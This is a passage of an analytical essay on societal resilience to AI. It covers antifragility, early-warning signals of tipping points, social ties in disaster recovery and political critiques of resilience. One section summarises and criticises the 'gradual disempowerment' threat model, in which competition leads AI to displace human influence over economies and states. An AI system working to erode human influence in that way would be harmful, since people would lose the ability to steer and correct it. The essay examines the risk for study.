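Critics object that antifragility is a new name for several old ideas. Taleb and West acknowledge that traders already had terms such as "long gamma" for positions that gain from variation. The underlying mathematics goes back to Jensen's inequality of 1906, and biologists use "hormesis" for benefits from small doses of something harmful. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* makes fun of how many different things Taleb calls antifragile, from taxi drivers to the Mafia.

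A shared name can still be useful if it leads people to measure how a system responds. But *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018) states that the analysis applies only where the response can be expressed as a number. A hospital can measure waiting times, but nobody has a comparable measure of a whole society's response to AI, so "antifragile society" is mostly a metaphor for now.

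People can also use the metaphor to excuse avoidable harm. Stolyarov argues in *Fragile Reasoning in Nassim Taleb's "Antifragile"* that Taleb wrongly treats most antifragility as desirable. A fraud ring, for example, may do better after every confusing new AI release. Taleb does condemn people who gain from shocks while others bear the losses, a concern he shares with political critics of resilience.

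His warning that systems weaken without small stresses has some support. Foresters who sprayed against the budworm, for example, left their forests open to a worse outbreak. This is a reason to practise with small, controlled failures, but it does not justify leaving a known weakness in place so that people can learn from an attack. A government that did so would have to show that people could not have learned the same thing from a drill, with less harm.

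Gains from most shocks also matter little if one shock can destroy the society. Suppose a risky AI policy has a 90 per cent chance each year of making a country 20 per cent richer and a 10 per cent chance of destroying it. The average gain is 8 per cent a year, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, but the country's chance of surviving 20 years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

Taleb and West accept this point and make survival a condition of antifragility, so the point is a stronger objection to loose uses of the word than to their definition. When a restaurant in a city fails, the owners of the remaining restaurants can learn from it. If an open-weight model helped someone start a pandemic that destroyed civilisation, nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

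## Early-warning signals of abrupt change

A society that might not survive a shock has to act before it happens, so a warning would be valuable. Ecologists have looked for warnings in ordinary measurements, such as the amount of algae in a lake, because many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. This effect, called critical slowing down, could be used to measure ecological resilience, since it may show how close a system is to leaving its basin of attraction.

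### Why recovery slows near a fold

In the earlier lake model, dx/dt = x − x³ + h, the clear state vanishes at a fold when phosphorus lowers h to about −0.385. Near the clear state, the recovery rate is |λ| = 3x² − 1. It falls from 2 at the start, when x = 1, to zero at the fold, where nothing pulls the lake back. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains that the recovery rate falls to zero in any continuous model that approaches a fold.

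The most direct test is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. This is impractical for most natural systems, but weather and other small shocks disturb them constantly, so researchers can look for slow recovery in the resulting fluctuations. When recovery is slow, each measurement resembles the previous one more closely, which raises the autocorrelation. New shocks also arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded, which raises the variance.

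Suppose someone measures the lake at intervals of Δt, and a random shock with variance σ² hits it in each interval. Between two measurements, a deviation shrinks by the factor

α = exp(−|λ|Δt)

which is also the autocorrelation. The variance V consists of what remains of earlier deviations plus the new shock, so V = α²V + σ², or

V = σ²/(1 − α²)

The table gives the results for Δt = 1.

| Conditions (h) | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance, in units of σ² |
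|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| −0.3 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 3.2 |
| −0.3835 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5.5 |

The variance rises about 5.4-fold from the first row to the last, but most of the rise comes very late. At h = −0.3, the lake has gone 78 per cent of the way to the fold, and its variance has risen by only a fifth, while its autocorrelation has already tripled. Autocorrelation therefore gives the earlier warning in this model.

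### An experiment on a whole lake

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports the strongest field test. The researchers tried to cause a regime shift in one American lake and left a nearby lake alone for comparison. The first lake was full of small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. It had only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and another 30 in June and July 2009, expecting the small fish to decline, larger zooplankton to take over, and the algae to fluctuate.

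The bass also bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,300 of their young. A year later the lake resembled its neighbour, which bass already dominated.

Over three summers, the team measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every day by hand and every five minutes with floating sensors. The signals appeared in the second summer, when the variance rose well above the neighbouring lake's. For most of July 2009, about 13 months before the two lakes became similar, the recovery rate was close to zero and the autocorrelation was close to one.

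The estimate of thirteen months' warning is generous because it runs to the end of the transition, which was already under way when the signals appeared. The experiment did not test whether anyone could still have stopped the transition at that point.

Carpenter and colleagues also say they created ideal conditions by changing the lake slowly compared with how fast plankton respond, and by using the second lake to rule out the weather as the cause. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

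### False alarms

Much of the other evidence has no comparison system. For instance, Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis in which autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. Researchers picked those periods because an abrupt change followed, so the result does not show how often autocorrelation rises without an abrupt change following.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how this selection can mislead. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a threshold, and kept conditions constant so that it never moved closer to a fold. The population still collapsed by chance in 266 of 1,000 runs. When they examined only those runs, many showed rising variance and autocorrelation before the collapse. A long streak of chance losses moves the population in one direction, which makes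 neighbouring measurements similar even though its tendency to recover has not weakened.

A prosecutor makes a similar mistake by arguing that a suspect must be guilty because few innocent people match the description. In a large city, several innocent people may match it.

The statistics can create false alarms too. Analysts usually calculate the variance and autocorrelation over a moving window and test whether they rise. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) argues that the choice of window is arbitrary and that a common test wrongly treats overlapping windows as independent. With enough data, that test finds a trend whether or not a transition is approaching. Filling gaps in a record by interpolation also raises the autocorrelation artificially.

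### Shifts that come without warning

Some shifts give no warning because the system never approaches a fold. A single large disturbance can move it across the threshold, and so can chance, as in the simulated population. A system can also undergo rate-induced tipping, where it fails under a rapid change but would withstand the same change if it came slowly.

An institution that has to keep up with AI can serve as an example. Let g be the gap between its rules and the conditions they have to deal with, and let r be the speed at which conditions change. Suppose that

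dg/dt = r − g(2 − g)

The institution closes a gap of size g at speed g(2 − g). As the gap widens, its staff at first work harder to close it, but they become overwhelmed once it passes 1, and their efforts widen it further once it passes 2.

If conditions change by three units over six years, r is 0.5 and the gap stays below 0.3. If they change by three units in one year, the gap passes 2 after about 10 months and keeps growing even after the change stops. Until the fast change begins, the institution recovers from small shocks as quickly as before, so data from those years contain no warning.

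Warnings may also be short when one system tips another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) models a slow system that drives a faster one. If the slow system tips, the warning from the faster one typically lasts only about as long as the slow one takes to tip, however gradual the original pressure was. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) presents a new method meant to detect both kinds of tipping, but tests it on artificial data and simulations of an Atlantic current system.

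### Beehives, stock markets and the Atlantic

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2018 data from ten Italian honeybee colonies, five of which survived. Treatment kept the surviving colonies nearly free of parasitic mites, which destroyed the other five. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

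The researchers scored how well each signal separated the two groups, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

| Signal | Daily averages | 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Average temperature was the best warning signal, and using it requires no theory of tipping points. But a warning rule based on it and the 20-minute data eventually gave warnings for all ten hives, including the five that survived.

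Ten hives are too few to be conclusive, and temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength. But the researchers also simulated a collapsing colony and found no lasting, statistically significant signal in a year of data. They needed about 1,600 days of data to find one, and infested colonies can collapse within one or two years.

In financial markets, a reliable warning may stop working once traders know about it, because they profit from the pattern until it disappears. Scheffer and colleagues report that volatility rises before some market events but is low before others. In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined American and European share indices before major crashes. They found rising variance but no critical slowing down, and concluded that the crashes probably did not result from approaching a tipping point.

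Climate scientists disagree about whether these signals can date a future collapse. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures to estimate that the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, would collapse around 2057, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in 2024 that the uncertainties were far larger, and that the same approach gave dates from 2050 to 8065 once they were included. Their reply shows that the record cannot supply a useful date, but it does not show that the current is safe.

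### What an AI warning would need

To detect an AI-driven regime shift from early-warning signals, analysts would first have to say which regime they expect to end and what might replace it. They would also need a long series of frequent measurements, made with the same method throughout, and the system would have to approach the threshold slowly.

The need for a long data series is a serious obstacle. Suppose public trust in recorded evidence recovers from small shocks at a rate of 2 per month, and this slows to 0.86, as in the first two rows of the lake table. With monthly surveys, an analyst would need about seven years of data before the change and seven after it for the two autocorrelations to differ by two standard errors. Daily surveys would reduce each period to about 18 months, but more frequent surveys would hardly help. These figures assume perfect surveys. AI would also change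 a great deal in 14 years, so the approach to a tipping point would hardly be slow.

| Series | Possible regime shift | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of trust in recordings | Distrust that sustains itself | Surveys are infrequent, and new wording can look like a change in trust |
| Entry-level employment | Too few experienced people left to train juniors | Interest rates also affect hiring, and training takes years to recover |
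| Fraud losses | Investigators so overwhelmed that fraud stays high | Victims may report more when banks offer refunds, and a new AI tool can cause a sudden jump |

The case for a second regime is perhaps strongest for entry-level employment, but this method suits it poorly. If a profession takes years to recover from a shock, analysts may need decades of data to detect that its recovery is slowing.

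Fraud is more promising because a bank can directly measure how quickly it recovers. Suppose a surge leaves it with 1,000 extra cases, and the excess halves in two weeks. A year later, after a similar surge, halving the excess takes six weeks. The recovery rate has fallen from about 0.35 to 0.12 per week. This slowdown is a good reason to look for the cause, but it does not prove that a fold is near, since the bank may have lost some investigators.

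Some recent research on AI and the economy looks for leading indicators instead of slowing recovery. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (2025) examines whether online discussion can reveal labour market changes earlier than job postings and surveys. Discussion is frequent enough for such a test, but it may increase because AI is in the news.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models a crisis in which AI displaces workers, who then spend less. It proposes indicators to monitor and warns that GDP, productivity and company earnings may look healthy while consumers have less to spend. It also says that a crisis as large as the one it models is unlikely if its crisis indicators show no signs of a crisis through 2028 and there are strong signs of the mechanisms that work against one. These conditions make the forecast easier to check than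 a general warning that a tipping point is near.

So far, abrupt change may be the wrong thing to look for in employment. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) found gradual uptake, unequal adoption and modest immediate effects in labour force surveys and administrative data, though it covers only the early stages of AI's spread.

### Gradual disempowerment

A harder case for early warning is a slow loss of human influence over society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any plan by AI systems to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

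1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and thought.
2. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, competition pushes firms and governments to rely on people less.
3. People then lose influence. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as some oil-rich states do now.
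4. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others, as when companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion.
5. People could eventually become unable to regain their influence or even to meet their basic needs.

The oil states are reasonable evidence for the third step, but they still need soldiers and officials, so they cannot show what happens when a state needs almost no one. The argument as a whole is based on incentives and historical comparisons, not on measurements of a decline already under way.

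Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance that could slow or reverse it. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise long before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect pressure from other areas to weaken it. Jedlička's objection is good reason to doubt the process would be smooth, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

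### Fold or steady drift

It is unclear whether gradual disempowerment would involve a fold. Kulveit and colleagues describe drift and erosion, but also reinforcing feedback and an "effectively irreversible" loss. They leave the location of any thresholds or tipping points to future research. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more threshold-like process, in which small disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe.

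An irreversible change may not be abrupt. People could lose influence at a steady pace and be unable to regain it, because whoever gained it would not give it back.

Suppose an index of human influence drifts steadily from 90 down to 10 but always recovers from small shocks at a rate of 2. Once analysts remove the downward trend, the index's autocorrelation stays at 0.14 and its variance stays constant, so critical slowing down gives no warning, although the falling index is plain to see. If the decline instead leads to a fold, recovery might slow while the index is still at 80, and autocorrelation and variance could rise before people notice much change.

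An intermediate possibility, which seems closest to the argument, is that elections, strikes and consumer boycotts might correct mistakes more and more slowly as people's influence shrinks. This slower recovery would raise autocorrelation even if no abrupt shift were coming. Scheffer and colleagues note that the signals can also appear, less strongly, before thresholds that do not involve a fold. A rise in autocorrelation would therefore be a reason for concern, but a government could not tell from it whether to expect a sudden collapse.

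A sudden change can occur without a fold bifurcation. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone watching only wages would be reassured for most of that time. The share of tasks that people still do would be a better indicator, because it falls from the start.

Most of the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose are of this simpler kind. They include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the share of popular content created mainly by people. These measures would show a steady drift if companies disclosed the figures and researchers could still tell whether people or AI had made the content.

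### Thresholds and incident reports

A government can also set a threshold in advance and act when an indicator crosses it. This works for a steady drift, needs only a short record, and is easy for outsiders to check. It works less well near a fold, where the indicator, like the clarity of the lake, may hardly change until it is too late.

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure, such as an AI service that mishandles one group of patients. The number of reports is a poor guide to whether problems are becoming more common, because it also depends on people's willingness to report them. If a hospital starts thanking its staff for reports, the number may double even as the wards become safer.

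A ministry worried about the training of lawyers could use all three methods. It might fund extra training places if trainee posts stayed 20 per cent below their five-year average for two quarters. Reports from firms that could not find experienced lawyers would help it judge whether that threshold was too low. It could also measure how long trainee hiring took to recover after each downturn, and fund the places sooner if recoveries were getting slower. A false alarm would cost the ministry some money and leave the country with a few more trained lawyers than it needed, so even a weak signal could justify funding the places. Banning firms from using AI for junior work would cost far more if the alarm were false, so it would need much stronger evidence.

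## Social ties and community recovery after disasters

A warning helps only people who can act on it. On 11 March 2011, the first tsunami waves reached north-eastern Japan about 40 minutes after a huge earthquake offshore. More than 18,400 people died. Many older and disabled residents could not reach high ground alone, so their survival depended on whether somebody came to help them.

Researchers use the term social capital for the ties, trust and norms that let people help one another and obtain help from institutions. They mainly study how it helps communities recover and adapt.

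### Three kinds of ties

The political scientist Daniel Aldrich has done much of this research. In a 2015 article, summarized in UNC School of Government's *The Primacy of Social Capital for Community Resilience*, he and Michelle Meyer popularized a division of social ties into three kinds. Bonding ties connect people who are emotionally close, such as family and friends. Bridging ties connect acquaintances from different groups, and linking ties connect ordinary residents to people with power. After a flood, a sister might offer a bed, a colleague from across town might know where to buy petrol, and a contact at the council might get the road cleared.

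Aldrich (2012), in *Social Capital in Post Disaster Recovery*, explains how such ties could speed recovery. When Hurricane Katrina closed shops and hotels in New Orleans in 2005, neighbours lent one another tools, fuel and places to stay. Ties also help when a task needs almost everyone to take part. Residents of Village de L'Est, a New Orleans district, together persuaded the power company to reconnect them, while some flat owners in Kobe could not make full use of the city's offer to clear their debris because every owner had to agree. People with strong local ties are also more likely to return and press officials for what they need than to start again elsewhere.

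*Community Resilience as a Metaphor, Theory, Set of Capacities, and Strategy* (Norris, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) presents a model in which social capital is one of four capacities, alongside economic development, information and communication, and community competence, which is roughly the ability to solve problems together. In this model, a community has recovered when its people are healthy and functioning well, without large gaps between groups. The paper cites a study of two American hurricanes in which residents with stronger social support were twice as likely to evacuate. Their belief that they could get a lift or borrow money mattered, rather than how many people they knew.

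### Kobe, Tokyo and New Orleans

The 1995 Kobe earthquake started fires in Mano and Mikura, two neighbourhoods with similar old wooden houses and narrow streets. Mano had a history of local activism going back decades, and its residents formed a line and passed buckets of water. Mikura had little such history, and its residents watched their homes burn. This comparison, which Aldrich takes from Yasui (2007), shows residents acting collectively, but wind and luck also affect how far a fire spreads.

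In *The power of people*, Aldrich compared all nine of Kobe's wards over time and found that social capital predicted population recovery better than damage or economic conditions did. Nine wards is a small sample, though, and measuring the same wards repeatedly does not make it larger.

He had more neighbourhoods to compare in Tokyo, where an earthquake killed more than 140,000 people in 1923. Using police records, he matched neighbourhoods with similar damage and wealth, and found that those with more political demonstrations than average had population growth about 2 per cent higher. Population growth includes newcomers, so a neighbourhood could grow even if its former residents never came back.

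By spring 2007, over 90 per cent of the Vietnamese American residents of Village de L'Est, a district of New Orleans, had returned after Hurricane Katrina, but fewer than 50 per cent of its African American residents had. Many of the Vietnamese American residents belonged to a church that organized the return. The two groups may also have differed in savings, insurance or home ownership, so the church's role may not explain the whole gap.

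### Who survived the tsunami

The share of residents killed in the 2011 tsunami ranged from zero to 10 per cent across municipalities. In *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami*, Aldrich and Sawada (2015) compared 133 municipalities and linked lower mortality to social capital, using low crime as a proxy.

*Substitute or Complement?* (Ye and Aldrich, 2019) compared 561 flooded neighbourhoods using an index of non-profit organizations, community halls and other public facilities per 1,000 residents. Average mortality was 2.3 per cent. After allowing for wave height and other factors, mortality was 0.26 percentage points lower for each extra point on the index. The association was strongest, at about 0.7 percentage points, in neighbourhoods where residents had the least education and the lowest-status jobs.

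The index counts buildings and organizations rather than friendships, so it may capture effects other than those of social ties. A solid hall, for example, might save lives by giving people somewhere to climb. The index also exaggerates differences between places with very few residents. One neighbourhood had 45 halls per 1,000 residents, which could mean a single hall for 22 people.

Ye and Aldrich also claim that social ties protected only people aged 65 and over, but their manuscript seems to mix units. Its summary figures list average mortality as 4.629 for older people, which is a percentage, and 0.013 for younger people, which appears to be a fraction (1.3 per cent). The reported age gap, 4.616 percentage points, is exactly the difference between those two numbers. If the analysis used them without converting them to the same unit, any effect among younger people would look a hundred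 times too small.

*Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* (Aida, Hikichi and colleagues, 2017) used better data on individuals, from a survey that happened to cover 860 older residents of one coastal district seven months before the tsunami. On the day of the tsunami, 33 of them died. The odds of dying were about twice as high for people who met friends as for those who met none, but with so few deaths, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 8. Sociable people may have died while helping others or waiting for help.

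Over the next three years another 95 people died, and social ties now seemed protective. Of those who had not met friends before the disaster, 37 per cent died, compared with 7.4 per cent of the rest. Much of this fivefold gap reflects age and illness, which keep people at home. After adjusting for these and other differences, Aida and colleagues found that people who met friends died at a little under half the rate of those who did not. Some of the remaining gap may come from illness that the survey missed.

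These studies do not necessarily conflict. A neighbourhood where people rescue one another could have fewer deaths overall even if the rescuers run a greater risk.

### The Chicago heat wave

In July 1995, a heat wave killed more than 700 people in Chicago. In *Heat Wave* (2002), the sociologist Eric Klinenberg compared two adjacent neighbourhoods with similar numbers of poor older people living alone. North Lawndale had 19 deaths, or about 40 per 100,000 residents, and South Lawndale had three, or about four per 100,000. Klinenberg argued that South Lawndale's busy streets and shops drew older people out of their hot flats, while crime and empty lots kept North Lawndale's older residents indoors.

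The gap is too large to be chance, but the neighbourhoods also differed in other ways. South Lawndale was mostly Latino, for example, and Latino residents had low death rates across the city. Mitchell Duneier objected in 2006 that Klinenberg had used the character of neighbourhoods to infer why individuals in them died. Duneier interviewed people who had known the dead and said many victims did not fit Klinenberg's explanation. Klinenberg dismissed much of this as hearsay gathered years later.

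A statistical study of the whole city supported part of Klinenberg's account. Browning and colleagues (2006), in *Neighborhood Social Processes, Physical Conditions, and Disaster-Related Mortality*, found more heat-wave deaths where local businesses had declined. They found no clear effect from how much neighbours interacted or how far they trusted one another to act together. Shops that gave people a reason to go out may have mattered more than friendships.

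Observational studies of this kind can show that places with stronger ties tended to do better, and they can sometimes rule out an obvious rival explanation such as wave height. But they cannot establish that creating a club in a neighbourhood without one would save lives, because whatever led people to start clubs elsewhere may also have protected them. To test whether neighbourhood programmes change behaviour, a government could introduce them in randomly chosen districts first and see whether more people there check on their neighbours in the next heat wave.

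### Ties that exclude

Strong social ties can help a group's members at the expense of outsiders. In *The Externalities of Strong Social Capital*, Aldrich (2011) studied villages in Tamil Nadu, India, after the 2004 tsunami. Hamlet and parish councils sped up recovery by organizing their members and connecting them to aid agencies, but they also made recovery harder for women, Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste system), migrants and Muslims. An agency that distributed aid only through the councils could have wrongly assumed it was reaching the whole village.

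New Orleans had a similar problem between neighbourhoods. Aldrich (2018) describes communities that used their contacts with officials to keep out unwanted facilities, which slowed recovery elsewhere. The facilities residents opposed included trailer parks for people who had lost their homes.

Norris and colleagues contrast aid distributed by need with aid distributed by advantage, in which people with better connections get more. A programme that strengthens ties without considering who has them could make the second pattern worse. Social ties also do not replace public help. Jordan, Javernick-Will and Tierney (2016), in *Post-Tsunami Recovery in Tamil Nadu, India*, found several routes to recovery, all of which required strong access to government resources and good coordination among agencies.

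### When disasters bring people together, and when they divide them

Norris and colleagues cite 50 years of research in which most disaster victims behaved in an orderly and helpful way, unlike the panicking crowds often shown in films. Believing otherwise can lead to deaths. Three days after the New Orleans levees broke, officials moved police from rescue work to stopping looters, although reports of lawlessness were exaggerated.

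Some technological disasters weaken social ties. The sociologist William Freudenburg called places where contamination leaves people divided and distrustful "corrosive communities". In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, where the town of Cordova depended on fishing. Picou, Marshall and Gill (2004), in *Disaster, Litigation, and the Corrosive Community*, analysed a survey of Cordova residents taken about three and a half years after the spill. Involvement in the lawsuits and stress from them were both associated with more psychological distress and a stronger sense that the community had suffered. Those who had lost the most also had the most reason to sue, so the lawsuits may not have caused all of this. The litigation lasted many years, with a jury awarding $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994 and the Supreme Court cutting the award to about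 $500 million in 2008.

People can see what a flood destroyed once it recedes, but contamination may be invisible, and residents can argue for years about whether it is still harming them and who should pay. Natural and technological disasters can overlap, however. Most of the flooding in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina came from failed levees, for which people could blame engineers. Asking how a particular shock affects people seems more useful than classifying it as natural or technological.

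### Three AI shocks

The table compares a local blackout caused by an AI failure, a wave of fraud using cloned voices, and AI-related job losses spread across a country.

| Question | Blackout | Impersonation fraud | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can victims see one another? | Yes, the whole street is dark | Rarely, because many are ashamed to tell anyone | Colleagues can, but neighbours may not know |
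| Do they share a place? | Yes | No | Only where one employer dominates a town |
| Do they agree on the cause? | At first, but the utility and its AI supplier may later blame each other | They know it was fraud, but may dispute whether the bank should pay | Often not, since firms may also blame interest rates or weak sales |
| Does the shock attack trust? | Only if official explanations keep changing | Yes, directly | Gradually, if some people seem to gain from others' losses |

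People would probably cooperate in the first hours of the blackout. Neighbours could check on older people and share food before it spoiled. If telephones failed too, someone in the next flat would be more useful than a close relative in another city. The corrosive phase could come later, with a long dispute about whether the utility or the AI supplier was at fault. A government could shorten this phase by compensating households at once and recovering the money from whichever firm was found responsible. Residents might still worry that the AI would fail again.

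Fraud victims are much harder to find. Suppose fraudsters cheat 20 adults in a town of 10,000, and a resident knows 100 other adults there. The chance that she knows at least one victim is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. If only one victim in five tells anyone, the chance that she knows one who has spoken about it falls to about 4 per cent. Most residents would therefore get no warning from people they know, even in a town with strong social ties.

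The fraudster can also exploit bonding ties, because a cloned voice works best on someone who would do anything for the person it imitates. Norris and colleagues quote the view that a trusted source of information is a community's most important asset for resilience. An attacker who faked a mayor's voice during the blackout could use that trust to send people to the wrong place. Calling the relative or the mayor's office back on a known number is a good defence, because it relies on the relationship rather than the sound of a voice.

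Disaster research applies least well to job losses. Norris and colleagues define a disaster as an event that starts suddenly and lasts a limited time, and they exclude chronic hazards because these unfold differently. Mutual aid among households, like mutual aid among hospitals, also weakens when many need it at once. Suppose ten households each earn $3,000 a month and agree to replace half the income of anyone who loses a job. If one household loses its income, the other nine each pay about $167 a month. If five do, the remaining five must each pay $1,500, half of what they earn. Colleagues in the same trade are likely to lose their jobs together, so bridging ties to other trades would help more than ties within the trade, and unemployment benefits would help even more.

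Resentment is another danger. Norris and colleagues describe a study of six Guinean communities that armed groups had attacked. In the three most distressed, people felt neglected by the government and aid organizations, many believed that some residents had prospered at others' expense, and charity had broken down. War is very different from unemployment, and the distress may have caused some of the resentment. Still, a country where a few people visibly grew rich from AI while others lost their jobs would have some of the same grievances.

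### What AI use does to ties

AI could also weaken or strengthen social ties before a disaster. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and less socializing with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked to it more. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. However, people can feel less lonely without having a neighbour who would check on them in a heat wave.

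Expert opinion is gloomier, but it is weaker evidence. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 386 experts. About 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years, and 45 per cent thought people would be "a little" or "not at all" resilient to the change once AI was much more advanced. About half expected people to be at least somewhat resilient. These answers are forecasts by people who chose to respond, and the survey did not measure social ties or trust.

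The study of Japan's older residents suggests a better method. A city could ask its residents now how often they use chatbots, which neighbours they know, and whom they would call in an emergency. If a blackout or a wave of fraud came later, researchers could compare how people who gave different answers fared, without relying on survivors' memories of how close their community used to be.

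## Political criticisms of resilience

A survey of a city's residents could show who copes well when AI fails, but not whether residents should have to cope with failures that someone else caused. Political critics of resilience ask who benefits when a government tells people to become resilient. Most of them were writing about terrorism, floods and financial crises, before ChatGPT existed.

### Crises as a permanent condition

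Walker and Cooper (2011), in *Genealogies of resilience*, argue that resilience became popular because it suits a politics that treats crises as unavoidable. They compare Holling with Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist who opposed government planning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Holling and Hayek both thought that complex systems are too unpredictable for anyone to control.
2. If so, governments cannot prevent most crises and can only help people adapt to them.
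3. Hayek concluded that governments should interfere less with markets.
4. Resilience therefore appeals to governments that want to do less, and each new crisis seems to confirm that prevention was impossible.

Some of the best evidence for political critics of resilience is the 2007 US homeland security strategy, in which the government asked the country to accept some risk "as a permanent condition".

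The similarity between the two theories is weak evidence that one explains the success of the other. Walker and Cooper acknowledge that Holling never cited Hayek. They also describe central bankers who used the same ideas about complexity to argue for reforming regulation after the financial crisis of 2007. The third step is therefore a political choice that someone can reject while accepting the first step.

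In AI policy, the equivalent of the second step is the claim that capabilities will spread whatever anyone does. This is nearly true of an open-weight model after its release, but each release is still a decision. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. A government that regards every release as inevitable will never ask whether a developer should have waited.

### Moving responsibility to the people exposed

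Jonathan Joseph argued in 2013 that resilience, though presented as a concept about systems, in practice emphasizes individual responsibility, particularly in what he calls its "Anglo-Saxon" form. Critics call this responsibilization, the shifting of responsibility for coping with a risk onto those exposed to it. In *Governing Through Failure and Denial* (2016), Joseph similarly argues that when an international intervention fails, its organizers can blame the society's complexity and leave the people there to manage.

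Brad Evans and Julian Reid argue in *Resilient Life* (2014) that resilience teaches people that danger is permanent and that they should give up hoping for security, which leaves them with little reason to demand it. In *A social theory of resilience*, McKeown and colleagues count Evans and Reid among a growing number of scholars who see resilience as nihilistic. McKeown and colleagues themselves object that resilience doesn't explain why some groups are more vulnerable than others.

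Joseph's 2013 article relies on policy documents, which show what governments ask of people but not how much of the burden people end up bearing. People can also prepare for a danger and still be angry about it. A teacher who keeps paper lesson plans in case the school's AI fails can still demand a refund from the supplier.

The criticism applies well to some of the burdens AI creates. If 60 teachers at a school each spend two hours a week checking whether students wrote their own homework, the checking takes 120 hours a week, or about three full-time jobs, and the companies that make the chatbots pay for none of it. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may hear that they should have retrained, although they had no say in their employer's decision.

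Teaching people to recognize cloned voices makes them responsible for spotting fraud, but a government can still decide who pays when they fail. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic payment. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, and the developer of the voice-cloning tool does not contribute. So even an "Anglo-Saxon" country can both warn the public about fraud and protect people who are fooled.

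### Preserving the order that produced the risk

MacKinnon and Derickson (2012), in *From Resilience to Resourcefulness*, make three objections to applying resilience to places. The first is that the ecological concept is conservative when applied to society, because it favours keeping an existing system going. The second is that officials and experts define resilience for communities. The third is that resilience focuses on the wrong scale, since the forces that put a town at risk mostly come from the wider capitalist economy.

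As an alternative, they propose "resourcefulness", which community groups would develop for themselves. A resourceful community has, roughly, the money, knowledge and recognition to pursue its own aims, which may include changing the system that put it at risk.

All three objections have some force for AI. A hospital that gets better at surviving outages may find it easier to stay dependent on the supplier that causes them. The managers and the supplier may decide which outages are acceptable without asking the nurses. And no single hospital can change how a developer trains its models. A resourceful hospital could refuse the service or join other hospitals to demand better terms, but it would still need a backup while it negotiated.

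This criticism is in some tension with that of Walker and Cooper, who complain that resilience demands endless adaptation. Both can be right if the economic order stays the same while the people within it have to keep changing. But then a critic has to say which part of the order is at fault, because it also includes hospitals and emergency services.

### New Orleans after Katrina

Walker and Cooper use New Orleans as an example. They say that the Department of Homeland Security wanted to use disasters such as Hurricane Katrina to transform cities, and that the rebuilding of New Orleans selectively excluded the African American poor.

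Some evidence supports this. In December 2007, the city council approved the demolition of about 4,500 public housing flats. Louisiana's federally funded Road Home programme gave homeowners rebuilding grants based on the house's value before the storm or the cost of repairs, whichever was lower. Suppose two identical houses each needed $150,000 of repairs, but one had been worth $200,000 and the other, in a poorer and mostly black neighbourhood, $80,000. Before deductions for insurance, the first owner could receive $150,000 and the second only $80,000. The second owner would have to find another $70,000 or leave. Fair-housing groups sued, and a 2011 settlement provided about $62 million more for homeowners.

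Many residents also tried to sue the Army Corps of Engineers over the failed levees, but a federal judge ruled in 2008 that a 1928 law protected the government from such claims. Taxpayers paid for some of the damage through Road Home, but the residents had no right to full compensation from the agency that built the levees.

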